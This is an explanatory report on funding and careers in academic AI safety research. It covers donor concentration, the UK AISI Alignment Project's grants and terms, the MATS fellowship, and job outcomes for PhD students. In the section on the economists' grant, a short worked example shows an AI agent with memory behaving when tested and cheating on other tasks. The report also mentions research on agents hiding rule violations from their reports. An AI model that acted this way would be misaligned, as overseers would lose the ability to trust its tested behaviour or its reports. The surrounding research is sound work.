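AI companies give academics cash, free use of their models, or both. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropies, and put more than $10 million into it for outside researchers. OpenAI has since contributed £5.6 million to an alignment research fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A grant from that fund is better for an academic than one directly from OpenAI, because the institute chooses the winners and would still exist if OpenAI reorganised again.

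Smaller offers, such as Microsoft's $25,000 gift to NYU's alignment group in July 2026, are easier to get but change less for a lab. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its models, a little over 1% of the invented lab's computing budget, and Anthropic gives credits to outside researchers who study safety. Credits suit a lab that mostly queries commercial models, but they can't pay a student, and they tie the project to a product the company may withdraw before the paper is published.

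A reviewer may ask a professor who accepts a company's money to study its models whether the lab would have published a result that embarrassed the company. The question is easier to answer if the money was an unrestricted gift than if it came with a contract that lets the company see drafts. Relying on the company for free access to its models is harder to fix, because the lab can't do its next study if the company ends that access.

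### How much comes from one donor

Coefficient Giving is now by far the most important private donor to the field. Transformer reports that it put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, or over $100 million a year. That total includes funding for policy groups, training programmes and nonprofits, so it is a poor guide to how much universities received.

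A rough estimate for academics can start from the main competitions that they could enter between 2023 and 2025:

| Competition | Announced size | Of which Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's safety programme | $20 million | $5 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $10 million | None |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | None |
| Schmidt Sciences' safety projects | $10 million | None |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $40 million | $40 million |
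| Total | $90 million | $45 million |

On these figures, one donor supplied half of the money. Adding the British fund, worth £27 million or roughly $36 million, lowers that donor's share to a little over a third. The estimate is crude because it uses announced budgets, and some of each went to nonprofits. It also leaves out general federal grants, which support a good deal of interpretability and robustness research under other names, so it overstates the donor's share. But it understates that share by leaving out grants that donors make without a competition, such as the $2.6 million for computing at Steinhardt's lab. The donor's true share is probably well below half for a lab that works on robustness, but could easily be above half for one that works on scheming or control.

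Companies spend far more than any of these programmes on their own safety teams, but a professor can't apply for that money.

### Do a few donors steer the field?

Critics think this concentration distorts research. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, describes a community where donors, nonprofits and company researchers share workplaces and friends, and where a few ideas can dominate. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to it. Transformer also quotes researchers who compare recent studies of scheming AI with the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped apes could talk overinterpreted the animals' behaviour. The researchers worry that a close-knit group already convinced of the danger will make the same mistake.

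The Future Fund's own numbers partly support the charge. It advertised its open call widely to attract people from outside its circle, but reported that most of the applications it liked came from people already working in its chosen areas or from the effective altruism community. Outsiders may have written weaker proposals, or the staff may have found familiar ideas more convincing. Either way, a computer science professor with no contacts in the community was at a disadvantage, even though anyone could apply.

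The usual reply is that these donors funded the work when almost nobody else would. Transformer itself describes federal agencies as having "a limited appetite for alignment research". The record fits this fairly well. Open Philanthropy was funding Steinhardt's students in 2019, more than three years before NSF opened its programme, and it also supplied a quarter of that programme's money. Most of the federal money went to work on robots, vehicles and control systems. Without the private donors, alignment research would probably have had fewer academics, rather than the same number with more varied views.

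That reply explains how the field came to depend on so few people, but the dependence is still risky. A donor can affect a lab's choices without telling it what to find. If a professor knows that one foundation provides most of the money for a topic, the safest proposal is one that the foundation's staff already consider promising. Donors also change their minds. In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, stopped funding several smaller causes for reasons that had little to do with a shortage of money. AI safety was not among them, but the grantees in those causes had about as little say in the decision as the Future Fund's grantees had in its collapse.

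The charge of steering is weaker for the grants that most academics get. Tests of legal skill and studies of persuasion would interest people who have never worried about extinction, so the professors who ran them could take the same work to an ordinary funder. Steering is a bigger problem for research that only one or two donors consider important. An assistant professor doing such research needs a donor's approval to keep their students and the approval of unconvinced outsiders to get tenure, and the same paper may not win both.

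## The UK's Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, opened a funding competition for alignment research called the Alignment Project. Alignment research had depended heavily on a few private donors. The institute wanted applicants from fields that had never worked on AI safety. It funded 60 projects and then dropped its plan for a second round in 2026. The institute's rules and announcements are good evidence about the terms of the grants, but the projects are less than a year old, so there is little evidence yet of how they affect careers.

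### Size and odds

The institute launched the fund with just over £15 million, a figure some sources still cite. The original partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million because OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and several other funders had joined, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

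Researchers in any country could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, plus credits for cloud computing and commercial models, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Amazon's cloud credits were worth £5 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Split equally among 60 projects, that would be about $110,000 each, more than the invented lab spends on computing in a year.

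The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of all applications. The winners were in eight countries, according to a government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short of funding them. New partners contributed £12 million, but about 40 shortlisted projects still went unfunded.

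The £27 million works out to an average of £450,000 (about $600,000) for each of the 60 projects. Irving's figures imply an average closer to £300,000 ($400,000), so either the winning projects were larger than most or the £27 million includes computing. Either amount would pay for two or three of the hypothetical lab's students for two years, before overhead.

For most professors, that isn't enough money to justify changing topics. A 7.5% chance of $300,000 a year has an expected value of $22,500 a year, far below the $160,000 that the hypothetical lab would need by Myers's estimate. But the first stage required only a short expression of interest, so entering the competition took far less time than writing a full federal proposal.

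### Problems written for other fields

Academics new to AI safety often don't know which questions are worth working on. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts open problems by discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own field.

The list for complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, is long and specific. Much of it concerns debate, the method that Bowman's group at NYU tested with human debaters. In a newer version, a "prover" breaks a hard claim into smaller ones, and an "estimator" judges how likely each is to be true. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. But their proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this as probably unavoidable and invites readers to prove it or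 find a counterexample.

A complexity theorist could work on that problem without training a language model, and could submit a good answer to the theory conferences where they already publish. The same people would still write their tenure letters. Working on the problem is therefore one of the safest ways for an untenured academic to enter the field.

Statisticians would recognise one problem on the same list, which is that an AI system may support a claim with many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. If each piece alone doubles the odds that the claim is true, ten independent pieces multiply the odds by 1,024, while ten copies of one piece only double them. Another problem is to estimate the chance of a rare failure without relying on sampling. With sampling alone, the invented lab would need about 3,000 scenarios with no hidden violations to support a claim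 that its agent hides violations less than 0.1% of the time.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is the closest match for statisticians among the lists. It covers why a model that does well on its training objective may still act unsafely when its inputs change. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers incentives that would lead strategic AI agents to behave well.

The lists also have drawbacks for newcomers. In a post announcing the fund, UK AISI said that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the safety community underrated, and that many of the questions concerned debate, a method Irving co-invented, because its own teams and collaborators had focused on it. A newcomer who takes a problem from the lists is therefore joining one group's research programme, and may find few readers outside it.

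AI systems are also getting better at proving clearly stated theorems. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving later co-founded, cites the recent disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as a dramatic example, and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. An assistant professor who plans two years of work around one listed theorem could find that an AI proves it first. Working out what "honest" should mean for an AI debater, another problem on the complexity list, looks safer.

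### Who counts as a newcomer

In its grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, the government welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the research areas. The institute also invited people who verify software and mathematics to its alignment conference, in a post on Lean Zulip (2025), a chat forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) warns career changers that approval is less likely without evidence that they have delivered work in the field. The grants also don't cover training, because the institute expects teams to already have the skills they need. These rules suit an accomplished economist who is new to AI safety, but a computer-vision lab whose students need six months to learn about language models would have to pay for those months itself.

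Applicants rejected at the first stage got no feedback. The institute assigned each shortlisted applicant one of its researchers, who spent about three or four weeks helping to improve the proposal but did not sit on the final panel. Winners can expect roughly monthly calls with this researcher during the project. For an academic whose department has nobody else working on alignment, that contact may be as valuable as some of the funding.

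### Economists, physicists and statisticians

The projects the institute publicised include two led by academics from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists known for their work on how rules and information shape people's choices. They are applying that work to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember.

Memory can change whether an AI agent cheats. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by cheating on a task but loses 9 if the task is a test. If one task in five is a test and the agent can't tell which, it loses 1 point on average by cheating (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it behaves. If it remembers how many tasks it has done and knows that the test always comes first, it can behave on the test and cheat on the other four tasks.

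Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. In 2022, Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca published an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant will pay to test it at a larger scale and to see whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

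In both projects, the researchers applied their existing methods to new problems. This probably changes their labs only slightly, since students can still learn and publish in the parent discipline. It is too early to tell whether the grants will lead to new hires or lasting alignment groups. The examples also come from researchers who face very little career risk, because Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs and Silverstein is a long-established professor.

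Two Canadian winners, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are statisticians at the University of Alberta, but they were not new to AI. Both already held national AI chairs, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta AI institute where they are fellows.

Junior academics can get involved at less risk to their careers by advising the fund, which counts as service in a tenure file and doesn't require changing what a lab does. Two of the seven expert advisers UK AISI lists are assistant professors from other fields: Andrea Lincoln, a theoretical computer scientist at Boston University, and Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at NYU.

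Daniel Murfet took a much bigger risk by giving up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Tenure protects professors who change topics within a university, but they lose it if the new work requires them to leave.

### After the first project

The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it paid for them directly. The shorter limit is probably because the government's financial year ends in March and the institute planned to choose winners in November. Six months is long enough for one paper if nothing goes wrong.

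The grant can pay PhD students for work on the project, but the institute doesn't intend it to cover a full four-year PhD. A student in Britain who starts with a two-year grant would need another two years of funding. In the United States, where the median PhD takes 5.7 years, the student would need another 3.7 years, or about $333,000 at the hypothetical lab's rates. A postdoc fits the grant better, though recruiting one can use up several months of it.

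Other terms matter to people without permanent jobs:

- **Leading a project.** The lead applicant needs an employment contract that lasts as long as the grant, so a postdoc with a year left can't lead a two-year project. PhD students usually can't lead at all.
- **Changing university.** The agreement is with the university, and the institute ends it if the academic moves. American federal grants can often move with a professor. An assistant professor who expects to leave before a tenure vote could lose the grant at the worst time.
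- **Unfinished work.** The funders can stop paying or ask for a partial refund if a team can't complete the project, unless it has good reasons. That is more of a worry for a group trying a new subject.
- **Publication.** Restrictions depend on which partner pays. An untenured professor should settle this before signing, because a paper that can't appear is worth nothing in a tenure file.

Universities receive the money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. A large university can easily cover the delay, but a small nonprofit may struggle.

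Grantees may ask for more money but are not guaranteed it. The institute said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. It now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. A lab that finished a six-month project in the autumn therefore had no similar round to enter.

In between, the people who ran the fund had begun to leave. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that members of the institute's alignment team were starting a nonprofit with Timaeus. Irving leads research at the nonprofit, which was then called Sequent and is now called Resolution. The institute hasn't linked the cancelled round to these departures, but the timing suggests they played a part. Grantees whose adviser left need a new one, and the people most interested in research on debate now work at an organisation that doesn't yet give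 grants.

A shortage of money seems a less likely cause. In October 2026 the government allocated £120 million to the institute for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*. But the institute can spend that money on its own staff, so a bigger budget doesn't guarantee university grants.

Other government funds vary widely in size. ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, about twice the size of the Alignment Project. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed C$1 million to four of the Alignment Project's grants, according to Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Each grant provides up to C$165,000 a year, and that maximum would pay for about one and a third of the invented lab's students. The institute's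 Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 a project, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

### Research with human subjects

Some safety questions require experiments on people, such as whether users notice when an AI agent breaks a rule and leaves that out of its report. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. In every discipline, researchers valued such studies more than they carried them out. Technical researchers valued them less than social scientists did and worked less often with people from other fields.

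The survey asked how much various barriers had affected people's research with human subjects, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. Worries about career and publication averaged about 1, which suggests that lack of time and money hinders this research more than fear of career damage does. But one PhD student, whose adviser cared only about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

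Cost explains much of the funding problem. One interviewee couldn't run a $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a major grant, while another said a computational paper costs under $1,000 (presumably excluding salaries). A lab could therefore abandon several computational projects at little expense, but one failed human study could use up most of a grant.

Bo and colleagues argue that funders have made this worse by mainly targeting technical work, citing OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project. This is their own conclusion, and the evidence from their interviews is more mixed. One interviewee who reviews grant proposals had seen promising movement towards funding social research. The sample also leans towards people who like human studies, because the researchers interviewed volunteers recruited mainly through one interdisciplinary conference.

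The charge partly applies to the Alignment Project. The institute accepted non-technical applications, and its average grant would cover a $300,000 study. But none of the three projects it publicised is mainly an experiment on people, and the schedule favoured work that could start immediately. Human studies need ethics approval and time to recruit participants, which would take up much of a six-month grant.

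## Jobs for students from safety labs

Students in a lab that turns to safety usually have to look for work before anyone knows whether the change has succeeded. Their adviser can use another grant to find out, but the students write only one thesis and have only one first job search. Most of the evidence on how they do in the job market is indirect, because national surveys of AI graduates don't separate safety from the rest of the field and few safety groups are old enough to have many graduates.

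### Students who joined for the old topic

Suppose the invented lab switches from language processing to safety as one of its students starts their fourth year. If the student takes the median 5.7 years to graduate, applications for academic jobs are due about 27 months later. Learning the subject and finishing a first study might take 12 of those months, which leaves time to submit the paper to three main conferences in a row. At a 25% acceptance rate, there is a 42% chance that all three reject it. In that case, the student would apply with three years of papers on the old topic and one unpublished paper on the new one.

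A thesis that covers two areas can also hurt a student applying for faculty jobs. Departments often advertise for a particular area, such as language processing or security, and the student may look like the second choice in both. A broad title like "evaluating language models" helps if the early chapters were about evaluation. Companies probably care less, since they can test a candidate's skills directly.

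The adviser's letter may lose the most value when a student applies for safety jobs. The MATS mentoring programme interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported that they learned little from ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to assessments by safety researchers they knew. They probably don't know a professor who moved into safety two years ago, even one who is well known in language processing.

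MATS also gives applicants a lower score if their research experience is in a less relevant area. In its scoring for experimental projects, research skills count for 50%, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, by 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it is distant. If each part is out of 10, an applicant with 8 for research loses 0.6 points overall for an adjacent background and 1.6 for a distant one. To make up 1.6 points, the applicant would need to score about 4.6 points higher for technical skills, which few could do.

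These weights apply to a fellowship, so employers may judge differently. They are also better evidence of who gets in than of who does well. In MATS (2026), an analysis of five rounds of applications, everything on the application form together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows.

A lab head can avoid much of this by letting existing students finish their old projects and putting only new students on safety. Bowman did something similar at NYU by keeping his older groups open. This is slow, though, because the last of the invented lab's four students might not leave for about five years, when an assistant professor's tenure case is nearly due.

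### Students who joined for safety

Students who joined because the lab turned to safety have a more coherent record, since their whole thesis is on one subject, and some arrive with a safety paper already written. Their main problem is that their adviser may know less about the subject than they do. The adviser can still teach them how to design an experiment and write it up, but is less able to warn them that someone has already tried an idea and dropped it.

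Newer students also depend more on the adviser's commitment. If the safety grant runs out and the lab goes back to its old topic, they are left with theses on a subject the lab no longer studies. An adviser can also leave for a company, as Bowman did. Xiang and colleagues found that doctoral students who had changed field graduated more slowly, which is a further difficulty for recruits from other disciplines.

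A second mentor from outside the lab would help both groups of students. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. An adviser who has watched a student for five years knows which kind the student is, but employers don't know how to interpret the adviser's praise. One project with an established safety researcher gives employers a reference they trust and makes the adviser's longer account easier to believe.

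### Where the graduates of safety groups went

The University of California, Berkeley has one of the oldest academic safety groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded in 2016. CHAI (2020) announced jobs for three of its PhD students: Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Jaime Fernández Fisac as an assistant professor at Princeton, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. The table also lists four people whose moves are well known: Adam Gleave from CHAI, and the former NYU postdocs Shi Feng, Julian Michael and Asa Cooper Stickland.

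| Destination | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Fisac (Princeton), Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Feng (George Washington) | 3 |
| Companies | Shah (DeepMind), Michael (Scale AI) | 2 |
| Nonprofits | Gleave (FAR.AI) | 1 |
| Government institutes | Cooper Stickland (UK AISI) | 1 |

Seven people are enough to show that all four routes are open, but not how often graduates take each one. People who did well are also the easiest to trace. Two of CHAI's three students in 2020 went straight to faculty jobs, compared with about 9% of American computer science doctorates in 2024. But they had joined a group that already worked on safety, and Shah's advisers (Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell) were famous for other work in AI. A student whose adviser has just switched to safety research has neither advantage.

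Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT offers little evidence so far, because a PhD student who joined in its first autumn and took the median time would graduate in spring 2027. At Berkeley's larger AI lab, this year's PhD graduates worked on subjects including safety and are leaving for faculty positions, postdocs and other jobs (BAIR, 2026).

### How many AI PhDs go to industry

People often say that about 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry. That figure is for 2020 and covers North American universities. The primary source is the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association (CRA) asks departments each year where their graduates went. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, from the university's institute for human-centred AI, charts the survey's results for the United States and Canada up to 2024:

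| Year of PhD | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Stanford HAI also gives a share of 62.75% for 2024. The lower figure seems to include about 17 graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation.

The number going to industry barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while the number going to academia nearly doubled. Academia includes postdocs, so the number who became professors didn't necessarily double. The increase may also have been temporary. In CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, which covers all computing PhDs, the academic share peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and fell to 33.1% in 2025, while industry's share rose from 54.8% to 61.4%. These shares are approximate because departments didn't know what had happened to more than a quarter of their American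 graduates in 2025.

When a lab turns to safety, a year without an accepted paper is a much bigger problem for the third or so of its students who stay in academia than for those who leave. It is harder to tell how those who leave fare. The survey puts a safety team at an AI company in the same category as an advertising team at a retailer, so it can't show whether safety graduates get the safety jobs they want.

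### The MATS programme

MATS gives much better information on people who want those jobs. It began as a small pilot for people who had taken an introductory safety course and now places fellows with mentors at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Its summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London and remotely. According to MATS, fellows received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing and meals.

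The twentyfold rise in applications that Transformer reported has made MATS very selective. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. According to MATS, a publication record was the most consistent sign of a strong applicant, and the most useful kind of reference came from someone at a safety organisation.

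Tougher selection at MATS hasn't clearly produced better fellows. Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. One longtime critic in the field thinks the typical fellow has got worse, and that many now know little about the arguments for existential risk. The programme's leaders reply that mentors mostly want people who can run experiments. Either way, rejection by MATS is weak evidence about a PhD student's ability.

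By early 2026, 446 MATS fellows had co-written more than 150 papers, about one for every three fellows, with over 7,400 citations in total. In the alumni survey, about 64% of the 106 respondents whom MATS could match to a cohort had published something since the programme, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. That last share was 22% in the latest cohort surveyed, which had had less time to publish, and 50% in a cohort from 2024. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

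#### Where its alumni work

MATS reports that 80% of participants who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that more than 200 alumni are at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research. About 10% have helped found a safety organisation or company. MATS uses these self-reported figures to recruit applicants, but they are consistent with how employers described their hiring.

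Outcomes in the first few months can be much less settled. Fellows who did well in the main programme could stay on for a funded extension, and MATS tracked one 2024 extension group until that December. By then 33% were doing independent research, 22% were in a PhD programme, 17% had no job and 6% worked at technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so succeeding by then. Some presumably joined one later, since the 80% figure covers people who had more time to find work. A PhD student who expects to go straight from three months at MATS to Anthropic may want to plan for a gap.

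#### Help and competition for academic labs

A lab new to safety benefits from MATS because applicants who have been through the programme already know the subject. More than a fifth of the 2024 group were in a PhD programme by that December. MATS quotes an earlier fellow who, in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, was still working on research begun at MATS. A professor who recruits such a student gets a project already under way and a mentor who can tell them both what has been done.

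An existing student from the invented lab could spend a summer at MATS, work on safety with an established researcher and return with that researcher's reference. When alumni described how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 new contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. The contacts and the reference may matter most to a student whose adviser is new to safety. The lab loses the student for the summer, and any paper will follow the outside mentor's agenda.

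The fellowship competes for people who might otherwise do a doctorate. Its stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, before housing and meals, compared with about $40,000 for a research assistant at Michigan. Fellows get a computing allowance of $12,000 for one summer, while each of the five researchers in the hypothetical lab gets $16,000 a year. The main attraction is probably speed, since a fellow can look for a safety job within months and a new PhD student has to wait nearly six years. OpenAI and Anthropic both hire people without PhDs.

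MATS is also large relative to the number of new AI PhDs. It moved to three fellowships a year in 2026 and would train about 360 people a year if every cohort were as large as that summer's. Departments in the United States and Canada reported about 459 new AI PhDs in 2024. The two groups overlap. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-director Ryan Kidd said that about 15% of fellows already have a PhD and 20% have no bachelor's degree. The median fellow is 27, around when many people are halfway through a doctorate.

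Kidd thinks many people should stay in academia and finish their degrees, and fellows with research experience do much better on average. Some researchers in the field go further and argue that only universities can train researchers in large numbers. Others expect companies to train more of them on the job. The disagreement is partly about what counts as training, since an engineer who spends five years running other people's experiments learns different things from a student who has to come up with a research question.

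### Plenty of students, few supervisors

Naomi Saphra told Transformer that "Academia is not hurting for students", and application numbers support this for computing as a whole. At 63 North American departments and schools that the CRA tracks, PhD applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to about 35,500 in 2025. New computer science PhD enrolments fell by 15% in 2025. A professor who moves to safety can therefore be choosy about students, as long as there is money to pay them.

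The remark is about people entering academia, who face a harder job market when they leave. The same departments awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16% more than the year before, so more graduates are competing for jobs.

Safety employers say they are short of people too, even though many apply. One safety organisation had 670 applications for a single job on special projects. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI was doubling, and that hiring managers have money but find it "extremely hard to hire". They lack people who can supervise others. One person on Anthropic's team had 18 people reporting to them. When supervisors are that stretched, a new hire who needs a lot of guidance may slow the team down more than they help, so employers turn away people they might have trained a few years ago.

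This is bad for junior applicants in general but may be less bad for PhDs, who have at least run a project of their own. Graduates who have supervised younger students also have some evidence of the skill employers find hardest to hire for. The hypothetical lab could easily give its senior students that experience by letting each one lead a small project with a newcomer. This is harder in a lab that is changing topics, because the senior students are beginners too.

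### Which safety jobs employers are filling

MATS sorts researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within someone else's research programme, "connectors" start new programmes, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects. In late 2025, employers of technical researchers mostly wanted iterators. But most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments. Kidd expected amplifiers to be most in demand over the next year or two.

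AI companies also separate safety research from the work of building safety into products. The product jobs require experience with large production systems, which a university can't provide, and companies often fill them from their own engineering staff. Jobs open to outsiders tend to involve testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and assessing dangerous capabilities. Many of these jobs don't have "safety" in the title, so a student who searches only for that word will miss them.

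AI coding tools are also changing what employers need from junior researchers. Employers told MATS that senior engineers got much more out of these tools, because juniors tended to accept badly designed code. They expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in about 2032, after the expected drop. By then, skill at running a professor's experiments may be worth little, but the ability to choose a good problem should stay valuable for longer.

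That is an argument for a PhD over a short fellowship, if the adviser lets students choose their own problems. The argument is weaker in the first years after the adviser changes topic, because the adviser is still learning which problems are good and may assign low-risk projects to get the lab's first papers on the new topic accepted.

This evidence comes from 23 interviews by MATS, which has a stake in the answer because it appeals to funders and applicants by arguing that the field needs more trained people. When a commenter on the report asked whether MATS had checked how its 2024 predictions turned out, the reply was that nobody had done so formally. The forecast that junior work will shrink seems the most reliable part, since employers were talking about their own hiring and the forecast works against MATS's interest in training beginners.

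### Other jobs with a safety thesis

Students who can't get a safety job have other options. 80,000 Hours describes entry to the field as very competitive but says that people who get in have many backup options. This is the judgement of career advisers who want people to work on safety, and nobody seems to have measured how often graduates use those options. The claim is plausible for most experimental work. A student who has spent four years testing language-model agents can write the code, manage the computing and explain why a test is misleading, and most companies that deploy AI need those skills.

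There are fewer jobs in theoretical safety work, and most of the junior ones are probably in universities, according to 80,000 Hours. A mathematician who proves theorems about debate may need to stay in academia or learn to program well. Narrow experimental topics are also risky. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind cut back some of its mechanistic interpretability work in late 2025. A student halfway through a thesis on one of the affected methods would have seen a major employer scale back work in their area.

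Faculty jobs are the hardest to get, whatever the topic. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of assistant professors at the departments it follows fell by 6.6% in 2025, and 90% of departments lost at least one faculty member. Those departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the next year, but that hiring depends on budgets, and falling master's enrolment is cutting the fees that many departments rely on. Even if the extra jobs appear, a student from a lab that has just turned to safety will compete for them with people who have published on one subject since their first year.

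Some graduates hope to work at a company and return to a university later, as people in machine learning often do. They need to keep publishing, and companies can make that difficult. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched safety papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A graduate choosing between offers could ask each team how many of the papers it wrote in the past year were published, and how long the company's review took.
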